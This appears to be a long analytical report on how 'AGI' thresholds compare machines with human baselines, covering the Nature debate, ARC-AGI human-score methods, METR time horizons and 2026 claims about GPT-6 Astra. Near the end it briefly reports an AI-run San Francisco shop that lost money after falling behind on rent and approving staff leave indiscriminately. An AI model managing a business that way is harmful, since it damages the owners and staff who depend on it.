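If a system has no rare skills, we learn very little about it from the same threshold. A machine that scored 3, 4, 16 and 46 on the four tests would outscore Eve on all of them and count as an AGI by this rule, but no firm would employ it and it would endanger no one. People who use "AGI" to warn of lost jobs or catastrophe would need another word.

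### The argument in Nature

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current large language models are generally intelligent. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

They argue that general intelligence requires only breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It does not require perfection, which no person achieves even in their own field, or mastery of every task, which no person has either. It also doesn't require a mind that works like a human one, or abilities beyond the human range.

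Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say the leading models have reached the first two. Few humans reach the third, and many never reach the second. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence".

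This resembles the given-person rule, since neither requires more of a machine than of an individual. But Chen and his co-authors claim that the evidence for a model is stronger than the evidence on which we judge people, not that a model matches any one person in everything. A few minutes of conversation are good evidence about a stranger because human abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 conversed fluently without any lasting memory, so evidence that is sufficient for a person can fairly be judged insufficient for a machine.

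The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. A table that listed a suitable answer to every possible message could produce any conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. We infer intelligence from people's behaviour partly because we know they have human brains. He compares this to judging by its looks that the fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, which is reasonable until you learn that someone has been making convincing imitations. Ignoring what we know about how a machine was made would discard relevant evidence.

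The reply is strong against inferences from conversation alone. It is weaker against inferences from a long series of varied tests, including new ones, because no real machine could store an answer to everything. Maudlin accepts that a table of all the answers would be too large to be practical, but says this doesn't matter because he only wants to show that the right output does not guarantee intelligence. That is true, but Chen and his co-authors did not need a guarantee, since they wrote that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates.

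### A different person for every weakness

Chen and his co-authors usually answer objections by comparing language models with people. To the objection that models have no body, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models need vast amounts of data to learn, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. David Duffy, a commenter on the Daily Nous report, makes a similar argument about memory. He compares models with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, and says that such deficits don't stop a person from being generally intelligent.

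Each reply may be right on its own, but together they follow the pattern "for every task, some person", with one person who can't move, others who misremember and another who can't form new memories. Hawking had an excellent memory, and someone with Korsakoff's syndrome can usually walk across a room. A system with all of these limitations at once may not resemble any of these people, so the comparisons don't show whether it has general intelligence.

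In the same discussion, Daniel Story finds a related inconsistency in the Nature comment. The comment starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but then calls requiring a body "an anthropocentric bias". Story argues that if the definition refers to humans, it is hardly a bias to consider all human cognitive abilities, including the control of movement.

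Nature also published short replies, including one by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. One of their examples is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently.

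The example shows a real difference in how the judgements were made. Whether it counts against general intelligence depends on the threshold, because plenty of people are also confident about news sources they know little about. Quattrociocchi and colleagues require reliability under uncertainty and the ability to transfer skills between fields without special training. Many people would fail a strict version of those standards, including most adults with a severe learning disability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept that result. They could also say that the standards apply only to machines, but then they would need a reason for treating machines and people differently.

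*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another of the replies in Nature, offers such a reason. The concept of intelligence comes from humans, so when people behave intelligently, no other explanation is available or needed. A language model works by a known mechanism, statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without appeal to intelligence. To establish that a system is AGI, one would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

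By this standard, if neuroscientists one day fully explained how the brain produces behaviour, it would follow that people had never been intelligent, or had stopped being so. The mechanism also may not explain as much as Vannacci claims. Everyone who builds language models knows that the models predict text, but no one knew from that alone which mathematical problems they would solve. Bergen, one of the four whom Vannacci criticises, says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

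### Impaired ability and missing ability

A person may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as one of the distinctions to settle before making claims about a model's cognition. According to ICD-11, people with a severe disability have very limited language and may also have motor impairments. A woman who can't speak or point reliably may know an answer but be unable to give it. A system with the same score may lack that knowledge, so the two could differ in ability despite their equal scores.

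This is a good reason to test people in ways that suit them. It also raises the threshold, because if her real abilities exceed her scores, a system has to match the abilities. But systems can also have abilities that their scores don't show, as Khoja and Hiscott suspected of models that did badly on visual puzzles. Anyone who makes allowances for a person's difficulty with speech should presumably do the same for a machine's difficulty with pictures.

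A stronger form of the objection is that the person has the general human ability but an impairment blocks it, while the machine never had it. This is plausible for someone who loses the ability to speak after a stroke, but less so for someone with a lifelong learning disability. Sansone and colleagues explain that fragile X syndrome reduces or removes a protein the brain needs to develop normally. The condition affects how reasoning develops, so there may be no intact ability behind the low score. One could still argue that the person would have developed the ability without the condition, but no test of present performance can show that.

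### What is typical of the species

"Humans are generally intelligent" may describe what is typical of the species, just as "Dogs have four legs" is true although some dogs have three. If so, we may call a particular person generally intelligent because she is human, whatever her test scores, just as a three-legged dog is still a dog. But having three legs doesn't make a stool a dog, and matching that person's scores would not be a reason to call a machine generally intelligent.

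The given-person rule assumes that a person has general intelligence because of what she can do. The most serious objection to using the least able adults is that they may have it because of their species instead. If so, the argument for extending the term to a machine fails, because machines have no species. The machine's supporters would then have to compare it with what humans typically do, which would make the typical adult the threshold again.

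Defenders of the rule can reply that the woman understands much of what people say to her, learns routines, and copes both at home and at the day centre. She meets different goals in different settings, so there is a case for calling her generally intelligent, to a limited degree, on the basis of her own abilities. This reply works only if general intelligence comes in degrees. In that case, there is no obvious point on the scale at which a machine becomes an AGI, so matching her would show how general a system is without settling whether to call it an AGI.

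### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that intelligence comes in degrees but reject the familiar picture of a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count.

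In the table of five people, the choice of weights determines whether the system outscores Dev. With equal weights, the system is far ahead. If mathematics and writing each count for a tenth, the new game for three-tenths and the building for half, the system gets 55.4 and Dev gets 62.5. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, since an employer of accountants would prefer the first and a courier firm the second.

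Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. They write that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel openly make humans the point of comparison in their own terms. "Familiar intelligence" resembles ours, and "strange intelligence" combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They add that one should say who "we" are, because a hunter-gatherer's intelligence may seem less familiar to a Western city dweller than a neighbour's does.

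Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with such profiles "savant systems", after people who combine a disability with an extraordinary skill. They point out that many autistic people find the savant label deeply problematic because of a long history of stereotypes. Comparing machines to disabled people can easily repeat this stereotyping by treating a condition as one fixed pattern of abilities.

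Their case against a single threshold is stronger for machines than for people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that human intelligence consists of separate abilities. But people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, which is evidence against Gardner's view, at least for people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that researchers on human intelligence already have a definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AI has largely ignored.

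The given-person rule does not require ranking everyone on a single scale. If a system matches or beats Eve on every task, it is at least level with her however the tasks are weighted. Such comparisons give only a partial ranking, which leaves many pairs, such as Ana and Ben, unordered.

Strange intelligence fits the rule's negative verdicts less well than its positive ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as their architectures differ. If every person, including Eve, has one of those advantages, no system will ever pass the strict rule against anybody. They would not conclude that all such systems lack general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a being that sees through them, but nobody concludes from this that humans are unintelligent. Matching one generally intelligent person in everything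 would give a system a very good claim to be called AGI, but a system might fail against everyone because of a single strange weakness.

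## How human performance is measured

Eve's score of 45 in the building is invented. Applying a threshold to a real system requires scores from real people. These scores form a human baseline if the people did the same tasks as the system. Whoever collects them has to decide whom to recruit, what to pay, how much time and which tools to allow, how many attempts to count, and how to combine the results into one number. Each decision can raise or lower the threshold.

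### From recruitment to a single number

Researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers as common sources of participants. It cites a 2025 review that found small samples, different questions for people and models, and results without error margins. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, drew its human participants from the researchers' professional networks. It has 31 participation records but no count of individual people, because its two sets of records identify them differently. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at planning experiments, used 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

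Pay affects how well people prepare and how hard they try. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, which presumably raised the threshold. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online, and their results varied widely, often because of differences in effort rather than ability. To correct for this, it defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, which it describes as the level of "the average engaged human". If every attempt either succeeded or failed, a problem that 6 of the 20 people solved would count as one that humans solve.

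Time limits matter most when a task involves searching. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding Korean information online, let four native speakers use any ordinary search engine for up to 30 minutes per question. They answered 9 of 60 questions correctly (15 per cent), answered 7 wrongly and left 44 blank. The score measures what one person can find in half an hour, and the paper warns against treating it as the limit of human ability.

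A human baseline depends partly on which tools people are allowed to use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents for businesses, let its human participants use the AI coding assistant Claude Code, so its human scores come from people working with an AI. *TasteVal* gave people and systems the same AI programmer, but people had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI. This gives a better idea of the experts' own judgement than the *AppSci-Bench* approach, but is less like how programmers now work.

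Researchers then have to combine the results from different people. Two people attempted each task in *AppSci-Bench*. The AI agent did worse than the stronger attempt on most tasks and failed to beat the weaker one on three. *TasteVal*, which had at least two experts per task, uses only the best human attempt. How high a standard this sets depends on the number of experts. The better of two randomly chosen experts is at the 67th percentile of experts on average, and below the median one time in four. The best of ten would be at about the 91st percentile on average.

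### Four human scores for ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how widely human scores can vary on a single test. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which makes them, intends them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (technical report *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, test-takers see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

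A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, traces where the human scores came from. The ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard listed a human score of 98 per cent, which came from one of two people who attempted all 100 private tasks. The other scored 97 per cent, and together they solved every task. An independent study of 1,729 crowd workers found an average score of 64 per cent on a different, public set of tasks.

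For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person. It paid them $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for each task they solved. Four figures have come out of this:

| Human score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 100% | At least two testers solved each task, or part of it, within two attempts |
| 75% | Average share of testers who solved a test item, apparently dominated by the easier public tasks |
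| 60% | Average human performance according to ARC Prize's website; the post's author could not tell for which tasks |
| 53% or lower | Average on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score AI systems |

The 100 per cent describes the group, and a group can reach it even if its members are mediocre. Suppose ten people attempt each task, and each has an independent, even chance of solving it. Each person would average 50 per cent. But only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure contain fewer than two successes, so about 98.9 per cent of the tasks would be solved by at least two people.

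ARC Prize closed the remaining gap to 100 per cent by excluding more than 300 candidate tasks that fewer than two testers had solved. The 100 per cent figure therefore results from this selection rule and is not a finding about people. The rule also lets in some tasks that most people can't do. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

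The averages might also understate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned money for each success, so the best way to earn more was to abandon a hard task and try another. The post adds that some tasks may have more than one reasonable answer, so even a perfect solver might sometimes miss the intended one.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its new model, lists a score of 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is far above all three averages, and only the group's 100 per cent is higher.

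### ARC-AGI-3 and the median finisher

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes tests of 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had no special training, and each earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game completed. They got one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

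The paper describes every game as solvable by humans, again because ARC Prize included a game only if at least two people had completed it. About ten people tried each game, and developers revised those that failed this test. The foundation tested 414 candidate games in total. On average, a tester got through about nine games in a session, so the "humans" who solve 100 per cent are many people who each played a small part of the benchmark.

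ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 per cent. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80.

These figures are higher because ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through games without trying, and counted a play as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves. The payment scheme probably lowers the figures, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so most of these players stopped long before the time limit.

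A system's score on the benchmark measures how efficiently it plays as well as how far it gets. If the human yardstick for a level is *h* actions and the system needs *a* actions, it scores

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but *VISTA* (2026), whose researchers used the official scoring program, gives the cap as 1.15 after squaring. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Good play on some levels can make up for slow play on others, but the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

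Squaring heavily penalises players who use extra actions. A player who finishes all five levels in twice the yardstick number of actions scores 25 per cent, while someone who matches the yardstick on the first four levels and then gives up scores 10/15, or 67 per cent. A critic who posts as momom2 calls the squaring arbitrary. ARC Prize says that without it, a system using twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks.

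For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the median as the baseline. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that nobody else could reach.

The human threshold for each level is set by the median player among those who completed it. Everyone finished r11l, so its threshold is the median of the whole sample. Only two of the twelve people finished the last level of sp80, and the slower of them sets the threshold there. The threshold therefore rises from the middle of the sample on easy levels to roughly the top sixth on that one.

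ARC Prize also calculates a composite best human from the fewest actions anyone used on each level, but the official score does not use it.

These rules explain how an ordinary tester can score well below 100 on a test that "humans solve". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI wanted its models to compare well with people, but the records are public, so anyone can check the estimate. It is also plausible given that 42 per cent of plays ended in success, since testers get credit for the levels they complete even if they fail, and lose points if they succeed slowly. Momom2's rougher estimate, from the graphs in the paper, was 40 to 80 per cent.

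### GPT-6 Astra against each human figure

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for the model, each from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

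| Human figure | Astra, standard harness: 62.7% | Astra, provider adapter: 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 100%: in effect, every level completed at the pace of the median finisher | Well below | Practically equal |
| 48%: the average tester on the public games, as estimated by OpenAI | Probably above | Far above |
| "Humans solve 100%": for each game, at least two people who completed it | The score doesn't give the number of games completed | Equal, because Astra must have completed every game |

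The comparison with the average tester is approximate because Astra's scores are for 55 semi-private games and the tester's 48 per cent is for public ones. The paper describes the semi-private games as significantly harder for both people and AI. The average tester would probably have scored less than 48 per cent on them, so Astra probably did better even with the standard harness.

Astra's score of 99.9 per cent means that it finished every game by itself, which the testers had done only as a group. Missing just the last level of a ten-level game would have lowered that game's score by 18 per cent and the total by about 0.3 points, and Astra lost only about 0.1 points overall.

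In the same harness, at a different reasoning-effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than what ARC Prize's summary calls "the median tested human" on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That person did not finish the hardest levels, so the result is more impressive than the description suggests. ARC Prize compares Astra only with the median, so the result does not show whether Astra would beat the composite best human.

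Comparing Astra with people requires choosing a harness that gives it similar conditions. In July OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when its reasoning was preserved and long histories were summarised. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The provider adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

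ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software built for the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

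People were also limited by time, while systems are limited by actions. People had 30 minutes, and ARC Prize stops a system on a level once it has used five times the human number of actions. ARC Prize set this cap to save money, because testing one model on the full benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but cost does not affect the score. A tester cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses, and Astra's best run cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games). If "human-level" includes costing no more than a human, Astra had not reached it.

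### Software engineers and ordinary adults

ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with people who had never seen its games. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares them with professionals. Its time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

The choice of person changes the unit of measurement. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at programming tasks that take an experienced engineer two hours. A beginner might need 80 hours, which would make the same model's time horizon 40 times as long. Most adults couldn't do the tasks at all, so there would be no time to record. Romero and colleagues regard time as a more meaningful unit than a benchmark score, but note that METR's sample of software engineers is very specific.

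Counting only successful attempts narrows the sample further. *Think Fast*, which also measures time horizons, based its estimates of how long tasks take humans on only the 495 successful attempts out of 733. People who failed had no influence on the standard, as with the median finisher in ARC-AGI-3.

Surveys of the general population come closer to measuring the typical adult. The largest international one is the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its latest round tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average across the OECD countries that took part, about a quarter of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, and a similar share did in numeracy. People at Level 1 can find clearly marked information in a short text and do simple sums with whole numbers or money, but tend to struggle when a problem has several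 steps. Many of them would have trouble with the written instructions for one of METR's tasks. A system can therefore read and calculate better than a quarter of adults in rich countries and still be useless as a software engineer.

Even this survey leaves out everyone over 65 and most of the world's countries. Romero and colleagues would like to compare systems with the whole world population. They start from questions with known results, mainly from international school tests and studies of reasoning. For each one, they ask a language model to estimate what share of humanity would answer correctly, given how the original sample did and how that sample differs from the world in age, schooling, health and language. If the share is *p*, the difficulty of the question is

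*L* = −log_B(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that a single person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

To check the method, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's results from those of one group within it, and the best versions made only small errors. That is encouraging, but people who took the same test in the same study differ less from one another than a British volunteer does from a farmer in Chad who never went to school. The method is also somewhat circular, because it measures language models on a scale that depends on language models' predictions about people.

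### Why the top and the bottom are hardest to measure

As more people take a test, the median score stabilizes, but the best score keeps rising. On the IQ scale, the best score averages about 123 in a sample of 10 people, 138 in a sample of 100, 149 in a sample of 1,000, and 173 in a sample of a million. A threshold based on the best person in a sample therefore depends partly on how many people were tested.

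The best human score also has no firm error margin. If ten randomly chosen people take a test, there is a 98 per cent chance that the population median lies between their second-lowest and second-highest scores. No such calculation gives an upper limit for the best score in the population, because someone outside the sample might be better by an unknown amount. The 99th percentile, which Burnell and colleagues use for their top profile, avoids this problem but requires a large sample. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one from the top 1 per cent.

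Tests make it hard to measure the lowest levels of human performance. Standard IQ tests don't measure below about 40, and ARC-AGI-3 has a floor too. In the public game ka59, three of the ten players failed to complete the first level, which is meant to be an easy introduction. All three scored zero, although one may have nearly understood the game and another may have had no idea what to do, and a system that scored zero would tie with all of them.

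The scale of Romero and colleagues is coarse at this end for a different reason. Its base is 10, so everything that at least half of humanity can do falls between levels 0 and 0.3, while the range from something one person in ten can do to something one in a million can do covers five levels. It is good for showing how far a system is above most people, but it places easy tasks close together, and those are the tasks that matter for the least able adults.

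Recruitment makes both problems worse. Few people with a severe learning disability would answer an advertisement, travel to a testing centre and sit through 90 minutes of puzzles, and the best physicists are unlikely to do it for $130. Most participants are from the middle of the ability range, so a baseline measures that part best.

### Is "human" a usable standard?

This evidence could support the claim in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human" is not a well-defined comparator, because people differ in education and access to tools. The paper adds that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or other resources. The problem is also practical, since a system scoring 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would be above one figure for the human average and below another.

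However, the paper says that a claim to AGI has meaning only relative to a stated set of tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. A human threshold can be stated in the same way. For example, it could be "the median number of actions among San Francisco volunteers who completed the level on their first attempt, without tools, within 30 minutes". This wording is clumsy but definite, so another laboratory could recruit similar people and repeat the measurement.

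The right sample of people depends on the purpose of the comparison, so a study can state its sample and still have the wrong one. A law firm deciding whether to buy a system should compare it with the firm's own lawyers, using their usual software and working to their usual deadlines. A government that wants to know how many citizens a system could outperform at office work needs a random sample of adults, and neither has to find a standard human who would suit both.

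The paper also proves that a system can meet a definition of AGI on one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix. The reply does not resolve this problem, so a definite human baseline supports a claim only about the tasks and conditions tested. Conditions can make a large difference. Astra scored well below the median finisher with one harness and about the same as the median finisher with the other.

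Readers can judge a comparison between AI and human performance only if developers publish how they tested the humans. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. If they call the participants experts, they have to name the field of expertise. If they tested no humans, they should explain why a comparison would have been inappropriate or impractical.

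## What each threshold says of the systems of 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and a few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's report *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The two men also didn't say which human Astra had matched.

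### Announcements and denials

Brockman was more cautious with reporters. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the launch briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, the Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

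Both Brockman and Huang had been more specific in the spring, according to R&D World. Brockman considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected an AGI that would still be jagged, but good enough at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His threshold is close to an every-task rule, limited to computer-based intellectual work, though he didn't say which human should set the standard. Huang said AGI already existed, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. Very few people ever create a billion-dollar app, so Huang's threshold was extremely high, but it covered only that one task.

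ARC Prize, whose puzzle games Astra had just mastered, declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in ability, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score covers a small part of "any skill". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, objected that Huang's announcement confused the debate because it didn't include a definition. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra falls below the conventional definitions, since progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability.

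The consultancy Forrester does count Astra as AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, which works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. Morris and colleagues also have a Competent level, but it requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester's has no human benchmark and requires only one domain, so a system that worked only on tax returns could reach it. The two verdicts on Astra could therefore differ even if both sides agreed about what it can do.

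Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived much earlier. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". His definition has no human threshold and treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

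### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive evidence that a system meets the best-human threshold came in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has verified the proof. *AI #196*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

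Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he didn't say which model he meant. Yann LeCun replied to Musk that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun also said that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

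Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Alpöge and Claude together outperformed every earlier mathematician on this problem. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. VentureBeat writes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the machines' results. A mathematician who needed a colleague for all of that would still be extraordinary, but the proof doesn't show that Claude alone equals the best mathematician.

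Another question is which machine to credit. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge, and Astra holds the record on ARC-AGI-3. The AGI Society raises this question about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. Combining these feats creates a composite best machine, which is as imaginary as the composite best human, so a fair test of either claim needs a single system.

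### Astra against older tests

Brockman and Huang named no test, so the AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. It first acknowledges that no test is generally accepted. Its list runs from Turing's Imitation Game of 1950 to recent benchmarks and includes several tests for robots. The selection below shows that the tests imply comparisons with very different humans. The last column is inferred, since most of the tests don't name a reference population.

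| Test | What a machine has to do | The human it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse so that a judge cannot tell it from a person | Whoever is at the other keyboard |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | None |
| Coffee Test | Enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee | Almost any adult |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a university degree as students do | A graduate |
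| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | An ordinary worker in each job |
| Marcus–Brundage test | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | Varies with the task |

The Marcus–Brundage test, by Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is unusual in specifying how results on its ten tasks combine. Success on any eight would be strong evidence of generality, even if people find the other two easy. Marcus referred to this test in his reply to Huang.

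The AGI Society has mainly benchmark results for Astra itself, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions, with tools allowed). Its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. The evidence for the Imitation Game may well include GPT-4.5, which passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

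The AGI Society concludes that the published evidence does not yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that it separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. This is sensible, because Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested. But the conclusion partly reflects how little anyone has measured. A machine that could do everything would get much the same verdict if its makers had published only benchmark scores in mathematics, programming and office work.

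### Todd's list of weaknesses, half a year later

The shortest argument that a system is not AGI is a list of things that people find easy and the system does badly. In early 2026, before Astra, Todd listed tasks at which AI was worse than almost all humans. Part of that list quickly went out of date.

Simple web navigation probably no longer belongs on the list of things AI cannot do. OpenAI reports that Astra fills in forms, organises calendars and updates customer records, and that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. It still missed more than a quarter of the marks, and OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. Todd also mentioned that AI could not pilot a drone, and browser tasks don't test that skill. Most adults have never flown a drone either, so the fair comparison is with people who have had some practice.

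The evidence on projects lasting more than a couple of days is mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rated Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for long pieces of office work. If the points work as they do in chess, Astra would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons with Sol, but this does not compare either model with people. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says Astra can work alone for days on tasks that cross several occupations. It also describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI. The shop lost $62,000 in four months after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

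Many human shopkeepers lose money in their first months, so the loss alone is weak evidence. Forgetting or misjudging the rent is stronger evidence, because almost any adult could keep track of rent. Todd's claim still seems right for projects that last weeks but is doubtful for those that last a few days.

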